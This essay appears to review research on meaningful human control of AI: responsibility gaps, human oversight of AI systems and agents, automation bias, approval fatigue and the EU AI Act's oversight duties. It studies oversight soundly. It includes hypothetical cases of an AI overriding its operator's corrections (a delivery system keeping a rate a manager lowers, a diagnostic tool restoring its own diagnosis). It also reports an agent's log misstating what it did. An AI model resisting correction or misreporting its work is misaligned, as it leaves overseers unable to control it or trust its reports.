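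Mecacci and Santoni de Sio present the rules only as an example and say that another policy could favour the driver's freedom. They leave open which reasons a car should track, because reasonable people may disagree. The scale therefore helps identify whose reasons conflict, but not whose should take priority.

### What people want and what they have reason to do

Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that the word "reason" is ambiguous. A *motivating* reason is what someone acts for, such as a belief combined with a desire. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. People can have both kinds of reason at any distance on the scale, since they can be wrong about their careers as well as about the weather.

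Researchers had mostly described tracking in terms of intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because the theory of responsibility behind it does. A drug addict who takes a drug because she wants a high and believes the drug will provide it is acting on her motivating reasons. She still lacks control, because she cannot respond to her good reasons for stopping. Similarly, a machine that only carries out its owner's intentions will also carry out the mistaken ones.

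This reading is better for the people an AI system affects. An applicant's qualifications are a reason to interview her, whether or not anybody at the company cares. A hiring program that cannot respond to her qualifications fails the tracking condition, even if it does exactly what the employer wants.

On the normative reading, the commander with the indiscriminate weapon is still to blame, even though the weapon cannot respond to the presence of civilians, which is a strong reason not to fire. Guidance control requires only that the process behind an action could respond to good reasons in some circumstances, and that process includes the commander, who could have held her fire. She had control and misused it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are therefore right to allow control for bad ends, since otherwise nobody could be guilty of using a machine to do wrong.

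In practice, engineers cannot build normative reasons into a car. They can only build in somebody's judgement of what those reasons are. The distinction still changes their work, because they have to ask how the driver might be mistaken as well as what he wants. But it gives a great deal of influence to the people whose judgement they use.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) raises a different worry with the case of a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will bet his child's college fund. This is a terrible decision, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. One good reply for Veluwenkamp is that an adult's right to decide where he goes is itself a normative reason for the car to obey. Designers could also decide that a car should not judge its passengers' destinations at all.

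Normative reasons are harder to assign to particular people than intentions are. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio hope that tracking will help identify who is in control, and this works for intentions because each intention belongs to someone. But many moral theories hold that at least some normative reasons are the same for everyone. If a child in the road is a reason to brake, it is a reason for the driver, the engineer and the regulator. When the car fails to brake, we can't use tracking to determine which of them to blame.

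Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders of the theory could deny that people share reasons in this way, which would mean rejecting many versions of utilitarianism. They could go back to motivating reasons and lose the support of the theory of responsibility. Or they could use the tracing condition alone to determine who is responsible, which he prefers. This seems right, since whether a system behaves well and who must answer for it are different questions, but it makes the theory depend much more heavily on tracing.

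### When the reasons do not settle the matter

Even a system that identified every relevant normative reason might be unable to determine what to do. Kozlovski borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Even if neither career is better, they need not be equally good. If they were, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would settle the choice, but it usually doesn't.

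Two patients who need the same organ may present a similar choice. One is younger, the other has more children to look after, and there is no common unit for weighing these facts. In another of Kozlovski's examples, an officer must decide whether to negotiate with mutinous soldiers or punish them. A program could score each factor and add up the scores, but the total would only appear precise.

Kozlovski argues that the scale of near and distant reasons cannot solve this, because it would have to give each reason a numerical value. This is partly unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who say that only the order matters and who are measuring distance, not importance. But Kozlovski's main point still holds, because ordering reasons by distance does not help the program choose between two patients whose needs are equally distant.

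One defence of the tracking condition is that it requires a system's behaviour to change when the reasons change enough, not that there be a single right answer. Suppose a program must choose which of two patients receives an organ. If one became too ill to benefit, the program should choose the other. As long as neither has the better claim, it can choose either and still track the reasons.

Somebody still has to decide how the program chooses in close cases, and this matters more for a program than for a person. Different surgeons would probably settle these cases differently. If every hospital used the same program and it always favoured the younger patient, older patients would lose every close case, even though the reasons never required favouring the younger patient.

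Kozlovski describes two ways for people to choose when their reasons don't settle the matter, and leaves open whether either would work for AI. They can arbitrarily adopt a more precise version of the standard they are applying. Or, on the philosopher Ruth Chang's view, they can commit themselves to one option and so create a new reason for it. Chang's idea makes sense for someone deciding what kind of life to lead, but it makes much less sense for a hospital deciding who gets an organ. Some theorists would have the program make no recommendation in these cases. That would make the program less useful if such cases are common, but it would leave rare and serious decisions to someone who can defend them.

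### Too many meanings and purposes

Another objection is that "meaningful human control" has too many meanings to guide design. The human might be the designer, the operator, the affected person or the government. The control might be over a system's training data, the information it receives, the decisions it makes, or whether society uses it at all.

People also want human control for different purposes, which require different arrangements. Suppose a program recommends which prisoners to release on parole. If the purpose is accuracy, an official should intervene only when this improves the decisions, and it may never do so. If the purpose is to have someone accountable for each decision, the official needs enough information to justify it. If the purpose is to let prisoners challenge decisions, they need that information too. If the purpose is only to reassure the public, an official who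 signs whatever the program recommends may be enough.

This objection succeeds against people who demand meaningful human control without saying who should control what, or why. It is weaker against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who define the phrase and tie it to moral responsibility. But they also expect meaningful control to make systems safer, and an arrangement that is good for responsibility may be bad for safety, or vice versa. And even if an official can answer for a decision, the prisoner may not be able to contest it.

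### Can one person understand a learned system and answer for it?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. If nobody can predict what such a machine will do, it seems unfair to blame anybody for what it does. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007 and concluded that armies should not use them. According to *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies*, on their view perhaps nobody is responsible when a self-driving car hits someone.

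The tracing condition requires the same person to understand a system and answer for it, but companies can easily separate the two. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a carmaker that knows the limits of its self-driving system but uses its terms and conditions to make drivers responsible for accidents. The driver accepts this responsibility but badly overestimates what the car can do.

In a case that Kozlovski takes from Baum and colleagues, an executive called Herbert rejects a job applicant called April because an accredited program recommends it. The program is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds for trusting it and cannot see how it reaches its recommendations. It would be unfair to blame him, because he could not have known about the bias, so he lacks what philosophers call *accountability*. He also lacks *answerability*, because he can't explain the decision, and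 *attributability*, because the decision does not reflect his values.

Whether anyone else could meet the tracing condition depends on what counts as understanding a system, which Kozlovski notes the theory leaves vague. Requiring someone to follow the inner workings of a large neural network, which probably no one can do, sets the standard too high. Nobody fully knows how general anaesthetics work, but anaesthetists still answer for using them because long experience has shown which doses are dangerous. Someone who has tested a hiring program on applicants of different races, and knows what the tests left out, could answer for it in the same way.

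A person may also know that a system is unpredictable and use it anyway. Like someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, she cannot blame the device for the result. However, the person tossing the coin knows both possible outcomes, while someone who releases a learned system may have no idea of the worst it could do. She is responsible for taking the risk, but it is less clear that she is responsible for everything that follows.

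Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, argues that facts about who caused what and who knew what are not enough to identify the responsible person. A search system selects the documents its users see, which shapes what they regard as sufficient evidence, so they can reason carefully and still go wrong. Kuilman therefore wants to add norms about what people ought to have done or known, and would place more responsibility on designers.

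A norm of this kind would help in April's case. If employers had to test hiring programs for racial bias before using them, Herbert's company could not plead ignorance. But the norm would be fair only if the company could run such tests. If the vendor refused access to the program, the company could still decline to use it. Tracing can therefore work for learned systems, but only if the duty to understand them is assigned in advance to people who can carry it out.

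### Responsibility gaps and control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They hold that some harms are nobody's fault, and that designers, manufacturers, regulators or others are indirectly to blame for the rest. We can blame an engineer whose carelessness leads a machine to do harm years later, just as we blame a drunk driver for his earlier choices.

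*Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) also argues that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. The paper defines a gap as a case in which blame is fitting but it is impossible to blame anyone. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But there cannot be a reason to do something impossible, so it must be possible to blame someone.

The conclusion follows only for gaps in that sense. If a responsibility gap is just a case where a system causes harm and no one is responsible, there is no contradiction. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would answer that such a case is simply an accident. They think it troubles people because people imagine a human in the machine's place. Sparrow, for example, points out that a soldier who did what an autonomous weapon had done would face a war-crimes charge. A machine with no moral understanding is more like a small child,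 whom nobody would charge.

The comparison with a child is fair, but we would blame an adult who gave the child a gun. The argument about indirect blame is therefore more convincing than the one about contradiction. It also addresses the fear that companies will use machines to escape blame, because a company that sets out to do this is itself to blame.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is a *control gap*. A machine has a control gap if its control over what it does falls short of the moral control it ought to have or imitate. The test is whether the machine exposes other people to more risk than is morally acceptable for a machine of its type. People can have control gaps too. A drunk driver has one as soon as he sets off, even if he hits no one.

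The people who design, make and regulate a machine have a duty to close its control gaps. They can do this by making it a moral agent, if that is possible, or by giving its operators meaningful control. They can also reduce the risk with technical safeguards, or limit where people may use it, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

A major advantage of looking for control gaps is that people can find them before anyone gets hurt. A test could reveal the bias in Herbert's program before the program rejects April, whereas the question of blame arises only afterwards. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that, under this approach, any machine that makes fewer mistakes than people do would be acceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the standard for machines may be higher than for people.

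That reply meets the objection, but someone must still decide which risks are acceptable, and to whom. Self-driving cars might reduce total road deaths while killing more cyclists. Passengers and cyclists could then reasonably disagree about whether the cars have a control gap. This is the same problem as deciding whose reasons a system should track.

In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke propose that people who use a machine for their own goals lend it their right to act. The proposal works well for someone who sends her own car on an errand, but badly for Herbert, who uses the program for his employer's goals and knows almost nothing about it. Treating the employer as the user would be more sensible.

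The claim that nobody can be responsible for what a learned machine does is therefore too strong, but a weaker version is still defensible. The argument about contradiction applies only to blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes gaps in several forms of responsibility and criticises those who dismiss the whole problem as false. Even if an engineer is to blame for April's rejection, there may be no one who can tell April why the program rejected her. Or someone may be to blame, but so many people worked on the program that no one can identify who. Veluwenkamp himself has since proposed, in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), splitting the concept of a responsibility gap into two, one for gaps in knowledge and one for failures of control.

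Closing a program's control gaps would reduce the number of people it wrongly rejects but would not help those it had already rejected. April would still need someone who could explain the decision and had the authority to change it.

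## Does a human supervisor give effective control?

Governments often require a "human in the loop", a person who reviews what an AI system recommends or does and can overrule it, in the hope that someone will be able to explain and change the program's decisions. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found that they rest on the assumption that people can do this job. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds the human-in-the-loop idea throughout recent American rules on AI in government, from the White House's policy framework to state legislation.

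### What a supervisor needs

Suppose a benefits office uses a program to decide which payments to stop because of suspected fraud, and an official reviews its decisions. Her goal is for everyone entitled to a payment to get it. To control the decisions with respect to that goal, she needs some information from outside the program, such as the claimant's own documents, and the competence and time to judge it.

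The official must have the authority to overrule the program. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, add that her decision has to take effect. A doctor who corrects a diagnostic tool has no control if the software then restores its own diagnosis. The official also needs a workable alternative, because the claimant is no better off if rejecting the program's decision freezes the claim for six months.

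Time limits how many decisions a human supervisor can review. If each case takes a minute, one official can review 480 cases in an eight-hour shift without breaks. If a program makes 10,000 decisions a day, she can review 4.8% of them. The office would need 21 officials to review them all, and an official working alone would have less than three seconds for each.

Reviewing a case is also not the same as correcting it. The share of errors she corrects is

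share of cases reviewed × share of errors recognised × share of corrections that take effect

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 daily decisions are wrong, the supervisor reviews a random 4.8% of all decisions, she recognises 40% of the errors she sees, and every correction takes effect. She will correct 0.048 × 0.4 × 1 = 1.9% of the errors, or about four a day.

By checking a random sample, the supervisor may still have reasonable control over the program's general performance, though almost none over whether a particular claimant gets paid. If she recognised every error she saw, she could use 480 cases to estimate the program's error rate to within about 1.3 percentage points. That is accurate enough for her to notice that the program has gone badly wrong and have it switched off.

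### Doctors and AI advice

Many experiments on how often people recognise a machine's errors concern *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

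*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review that describes the experiment, warns against applying these figures directly to hospitals because the experiment did not use a real product. The result is still striking because the readers had most of what a supervisor needs: the image, the skill to read it, and the freedom to disagree. Many stopped using that skill independently once they had seen the suggestion.

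Training in AI does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which trained physicians received either erroneous or error-free recommendations and could choose whether to use the language model. According to KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), confident but wrong diagnoses reduced accuracy by 14 percentage points. Explanations don't reliably help either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect.

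Doctors may still do better with AI overall. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested whether access to a language model improved diagnosis in a randomised trial of 60 doctors, all trained in AI. KAUST puts the gain in accuracy at 27.5 percentage points. A study of 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, found that correct advice made a correct decision far more likely, while incorrect advice pushed accuracy below what people achieved unaided. Patients therefore benefit on average if the AI is usually right.

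But that benefit comes from the advice and is poor evidence that the doctor controls it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also describes, doctors working with AI did better than doctors using conventional resources, but the trial did not show that they did better than the AI alone. If a doctor's review adds nothing to accuracy, it can't be justified as a way to catch errors, though there may be other good reasons for it, such as giving the patient someone who can answer for the diagnosis.

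Evidence from real workplaces is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by doctors with and without access to a chatbot's assessment of the patient. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, so the doctors were apparently not copying the chatbot. However, this could be because they never read its assessment, rather than because they weighed it carefully.

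Green discusses a clearer success in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a program scores the risk to children reported to a welfare hotline. For a time, a fault made it display some wrong scores, and the staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. They had also heard from the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had independent grounds for doubting a score. The radiologists had independent information too, which suggests that it is necessary but not enough.

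### Following unfair advice

Whether supervisors resist bad advice also depends on what they are trying to achieve. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and asked each to choose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. A third had no AI, a third received recommendations from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received them from a "generic" program that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

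The professionals followed the two programs equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the generic program from discriminating. Some also overrode the fair program to suit their own preferences. The fair program reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias.

Something other than inattention may explain this. The experiment paid participants according to how well an applicant they had chosen performed, and the generic program predicted performance somewhat better than the fair one (91% accuracy against 85% in hiring). Following it was therefore probably a good way to earn more. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

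A recruiter like this may have effective control over whether hiring meets her employer's goal of finding productive staff, while providing no control over whether applicants are treated equally. Giving her more time or a better screen would not change that. Her employer would have to make fairness part of her job and give her the guidance the participants asked for on when to overrule the program.

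### Approving what an agent does

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which supervisors stop paying close attention to what they approve because an AI agent keeps interrupting their own work to ask for permission.

The largest test of this comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check by an AI model blocked 89% of the same commands.

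Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it sells the agent and published the results to justify replacing human approval with the automatic check. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything they cared about. People may be more careful with their own files. But low stakes alone do not easily explain the decline within a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

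Adding a human check to the automatic one would have made little difference. The testers refused only six commands that the automatic check allowed. If a command had needed approval from both the testers and the automatic check, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People supervise better when they have fewer requests to approve and the requests matter more to them. Anthropic's users accept 97% of requests to run a command, but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts. The comparison is imperfect, since most commands are harmless and people may reject a plan because they want something else. Still, it suggests that the same people who approve commands with little scrutiny will read a plan.

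Supervisors can also miss errors in work that looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. On some tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the available tests did not detect, and the instructions warned that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. When they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

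Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven people in the first group and six in the second. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, but part of that gap may be the time it takes to make the fix.

Success also rose from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Everyone received this feedback, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of practice. Participants' confidence hardly changed, so a manager would learn little from asking them whether they are sure. Asking how carefully they had checked would be more informative, since they rated their checking as more thorough on the tasks where they found the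 error.

Better displays have so far made supervisors faster and more confident, but not more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant asked for extra dishes with a pizza. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and he believed it, but the basket contained only two.

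The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Another 12 people used it and the old display to judge whether the agent's answers were right. With the new display, they found errors in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. However, they judged only two more answers correctly (37 of 48 instead of 35), though the study is too small to rule out a real gain in accuracy. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. This rise in misplaced confidence is worrying because people who feel sure have less reason to check the answer again.

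Many people said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. That is a natural way to judge a colleague's work, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread one web page. The new display also repeated the agent's mistakes, showing a green tick if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement.

Experienced users seem to supervise AI agents differently from new users. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports figures from Anthropic on how people use its coding agent. New users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned to save their attention for moments that need it, which would be a sensible response to approval fatigue. But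 the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments, and an interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted files.

Laboratory studies may misjudge what supervisors do at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most of these studies use artificial checking tasks. At work, a programmer checking code may know it well, have 30 other things to do that day, and discover a mistake the following week.

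### The moral crumple zone

A person who supervises a machine may have even less time than a clerk with 10,000 cases. In the Uber crash in Tempe, the car alerted its safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact, according to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels less than four metres in that time. The car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes, long enough for her attention to wander.

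Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide and found no basis for charging Uber. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking at her phone and could have braked earlier if she had been watching the road. But Uber had chosen to run a car that could not brake in an emergency and to rely on one person's attention instead. Decades of research on automation had shown that people's attention fades when they rarely have to intervene.

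The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the driver's position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the organisations behind it. This is nearly the reverse of a responsibility gap, since somebody is blamed, but it is largely the wrong person.

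Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man after facial-recognition software matched him to a suspect. Officials blamed the arrest on poor work by the investigators, who had indeed failed to check the match properly. But if people often fail to check such matches, the department should have expected this when it bought the software, and blaming the individuals lets it keep using the system unchanged.

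Green finds a second flaw in policies that require human oversight. Besides failing to catch errors, they make it easier to adopt a faulty system, because the vendor and the agency can both point to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. A useless supervisor may therefore leave the public worse off than no supervisor, if the agency would not have dared to run the system without one.

Whether a supervisor is in a crumple zone depends on what she could have done, not on her job title. If the benefits official had ten minutes for each case and the claimant's documents on her desk, but approved everything without reading it, she would deserve the blame. If her employer gave her three seconds for each case, most of the blame would belong to whoever set the workload.

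### What Article 14 requires

The best-known law on human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or assess who can repay a loan. The developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to intervene and to stay alert to automation bias.

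The Article sets stricter rules for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted one in July 2026. The new date for systems that the Act lists by use, including hiring and credit, is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI built into products, it is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The EU delayed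 the duties partly because the technical standards for complying with them are late.

The 2026 regulation also weakened a related duty. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, which is easier to do and to prove. The duty to choose competent overseers for high-risk systems remains.

On paper, Article 14 requires much more than a person's presence. Together, Articles 14 and 26 cover the supervisor's information, competence and authority, so a clerk who signs whatever the program recommends, without understanding it or having the power to refuse, would not satisfy them.

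They cover time in much less detail. Neither limits how many cases one person may oversee, so an employer could train a recruiter, give her full authority and then send her 480 applications a shift. A court might decide that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" at that pace, or that "support" includes a reasonable workload, but the text leaves this open. They also include little about how the work would continue without the system. The overseer must be able to bring the system to a safe stop, but an office that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work may be unable to manage without it.

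Article 14 is also mainly about what the system must make possible. In the terms of the ISO/IEC specification, it requires controllability, but control needs someone who notices errors and corrects them. Keeping overseers aware of automation bias is a weak way to achieve this. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment were warned directly about the generic program and followed its advice anyway. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, but some of the professionals did the opposite and overrode fair advice to suit their own prejudices.

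The Commission's own EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from that experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The most useful addition would be a requirement that companies test whether oversight works, which The Parliament Magazine argued for while the Act was still a proposal. The word "effectively" in the final text leaves room for this, and the unfinished standards could still specify how many planted errors a company's overseers must catch under a normal workload. Without some figure of this kind, an inspector can check that an overseer exists, has a certificate and has a stop button, but not whether she controls the system.

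### Which failures design can repair

Design can help most with the volume of cases. The benefits official who reviewed 480 random cases corrected about four of the 200 errors. If a second program instead picked out the 480 most doubtful decisions, and these contained half of the errors, she would correct 40 a day at the same 40% recognition rate, without working any faster. She would still not see the other 100 errors, including any that both programs overlooked. The office should therefore keep some random cases in her pile to find out what the second program misses.

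Anthropic's product similarly uses an automatic check for routine commands. After the check blocks three commands in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. How well they review them will depend on how rare the requests are and how serious they look.

More thorough tests would also make some hidden errors visible. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study readily found errors when a failed test and a comment pointed to them. But nobody can write a test for a failure that nobody has imagined, so catching those errors depends entirely on the supervisor's own skill. Participants also did not stay alert for long after one warning. They found half of the hidden errors in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between,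 although these numbers are very small.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, interfaces that help people regain their understanding of what the agent is doing, and rotating supervisors before they tire. They also want deployers to keep people from losing skills through relying on AI. These ideas are reasonable, as was the display that listed requirements and assumptions, but most of them come from older research on automation, and companies should test them on agents before depending on them.

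An organisation can run such a test continuously by planting known errors among real cases, as airports do when they show luggage screeners images of fake weapons. This measures how many errors supervisors catch, shows whether they tire during a shift, and gives them something to find. It would also protect them from becoming a moral crumple zone, because an employer that knew its reviewers caught 14% of dangerous commands could hardly blame one of them for missing the next.

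No interface can help a supervisor who has no authority, whose employer rewards her for agreeing with the machine, or who has no alternative to it. The deployer decides those conditions. Design also cannot give a person time to react when a machine acts in a fifth of a second. In such cases, people need to set limits in advance or keep the machine out of situations where it depends on a person to intervene.

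Green would therefore make an agency justify its use of AI before anyone starts supervising it. The agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and give evidence that the people overseeing it can do what the policy expects of them. The public could then review and reject the proposal. This puts the burden on the agency because it chooses the system, sets the workload and can decline to use AI. If tests showed that reviewers missed most of the serious errors, the agency would have to change the arrangement or justify the system as though nobody were reviewing it.

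## How can AI bring individuals under outside control?

A supervisor who catches every error an AI system makes keeps it serving the organisation that employs her, but this does not protect people whose interests conflict with the organisation's. In *Beyond control*, Hipólito and Podosky (2025) argue that AI remains subject to control, and that the real danger comes from controllers whose motives may not match the public interest. If they are right, better human control over machines could leave many people with less control over their own lives.

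### The argument for growing outside control

The worry can take the form of an argument:

1. AI lets whoever steers it observe, predict and act on large numbers of people cheaply.
2. More and more of people's choices pass through such systems.
3. The people affected can neither steer the systems nor effectively contest what they do.
4. Therefore, other people's control over them grows.

Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that companies use algorithms in social media and advertising to shape what users do and think for the companies' own benefit, while users have little power over the companies in return.

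The claim about cost is the easiest to accept, at least for observation. A dispatcher with a radio might keep track of 20 couriers, while a program that reads their phones' locations can track 20,000. Predicting what one person will do is harder, but a company may not need to. Suppose an advert persuades 1 in 200 viewers to buy something they would not have bought otherwise. If a million people see it, the company will sell about 5,000 more items. It can therefore control total sales reliably with almost no control over any particular viewer. The same kind of influence on vote totals may be enough to swing a close election, but it is weak evidence that any particular voter is under outside control.

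Maas argues in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* that basic liberties, the ones people need to function as equals in society, increasingly depend on AI systems. But depending on an intermediary does not by itself give it control. The postal service carries letters between friends, but it has no control over the friendship as long as it delivers them all. An intermediary gains control when it can alter people's options and they have no easy way around it. A shopper who dislikes a recommendation can search for something else, but a job applicant may have no alternative if every employer in her field uses the same screening program.

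People can sometimes steer or contest these systems. Hamilton describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because adverts for rings might otherwise appear across his devices and spoil the surprise. He can evade the system, but he has to change his behaviour and still cannot hold the advertiser accountable. Other people switch to a rival service or appeal against a decision, and an AI assistant may help them write the appeal.

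Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the capacity for outside control is growing. For control itself to increase, somebody must also use that capacity for their own ends and steer people more effectively than whoever was in charge before. Foremen, landlords and bank managers controlled people long before AI existed, and a worker whose bullying foreman is replaced by a program may end up under less control.

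### A courier's right to refuse

A hypothetical food delivery firm uses a system that assigns jobs to couriers without anyone approving each one. Couriers may refuse a job, but those who accept fewer than 80% of their offers lose their Friday evening shifts, which pay best.

Rosa, a courier, gets 100 job offers a week and refuses 18 of them. Eight would make her late to collect her son from school, and ten pay too little for the distance. One night the firm raises the required acceptance rate to 90%, and by morning the system has applied it to every courier. Rosa can now refuse only ten offers a week. She still refuses the eight that clash with collecting her son, so she has to take eight of the ten badly paid jobs. If each takes half an hour, she spends four hours a week on work she used to turn down.

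The system is fully controllable. A manager changed one number, the system did exactly what he wanted, and he could change it back tomorrow. If he understands the system and accepts responsibility for the change, it may even be under meaningful human control. Rosa is still less free than before, because she could once refuse an eleventh job at no cost and would now lose Friday's pay.

Suppose the system stops obeying the firm. It has learned that stricter rates shorten delivery times, so it raises the rate to 95% and overrides the manager's attempts to lower it. Rosa gains no control when the firm loses it. She can refuse only five jobs, and nobody she complains to can help her. If engineers restored the firm's control and the rate returned to 90%, she would be better off, but she would still have less choice than she had at 80%. Making a system obey its owner can therefore help the people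 it affects, but only as far as the owner's goals allow.

### When control passes down the chain

The firm controls the system and the system steers Rosa, but the firm may still not control Rosa with respect to the goal it cares about. Suppose the firm raised the rate because it wanted food to arrive hot. Couriers who have to take jobs they dislike may ride slowly, or collect two orders before delivering either. Acceptance would rise to 90%, so the firm would control its couriers with respect to accepting jobs, but the food would arrive colder.

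A firm that uses an AI system to control couriers gets the result it wants only if the system applies the firm's setting, the couriers respond to it, and their response serves the firm's goal. Suppose the system applies a new rate correctly to 99% of couriers, 90% of those accept the jobs, and 60% of those who accept deliver on time. The firm then gets the result it wants from about 53% of couriers (0.99 × 0.9 × 0.6). Improving the software so that it applied the rate correctly to every courier would raise this figure only to 54%, because most of the shortfall comes from couriers who accept jobs but don't deliver on time.

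Chin and colleagues point out that a company steers its drivers mostly through constraints and incentives, so its control depends on how much the drivers care about them. Rosa complies because she needs Friday's pay. A student who rides for pocket money may ignore the new rate, and a courier with an equally good offer from a rival can leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) uses the term "exit costs" for what a person would lose by leaving a relationship. If her exit costs are low, others have little power over her.

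Couriers can also resist the system's control by acting together. Chin and colleagues describe a union as giving drivers more ways to respond. If Rosa alone falls below 90%, the system gives her Friday shift to somebody else, but if every courier does, the firm must give in or have nobody to deliver on its busiest evening.

If the firm rents the system from a supplier that offers no setting below 85%, the supplier also has some control over Rosa's week, although it has probably never heard of her.

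### Manipulation and shaped preferences

Outside control can damage a person's authenticity by affecting what she wants or believes, or her agency by affecting what she can do. A higher acceptance rate affects only Rosa's agency, because she knows why she takes the extra jobs and still wishes she could refuse them.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as influencing people's decisions covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Suppose the app learns that Rosa keeps working when she feels she is falling behind, and shows her other couriers' totals just as she is about to stop. If the firm does this deliberately and without telling her, it is manipulating her. Telling her what the app was doing might be enough to stop it from influencing her, but it would not help with the acceptance rate, which the firm announced openly.

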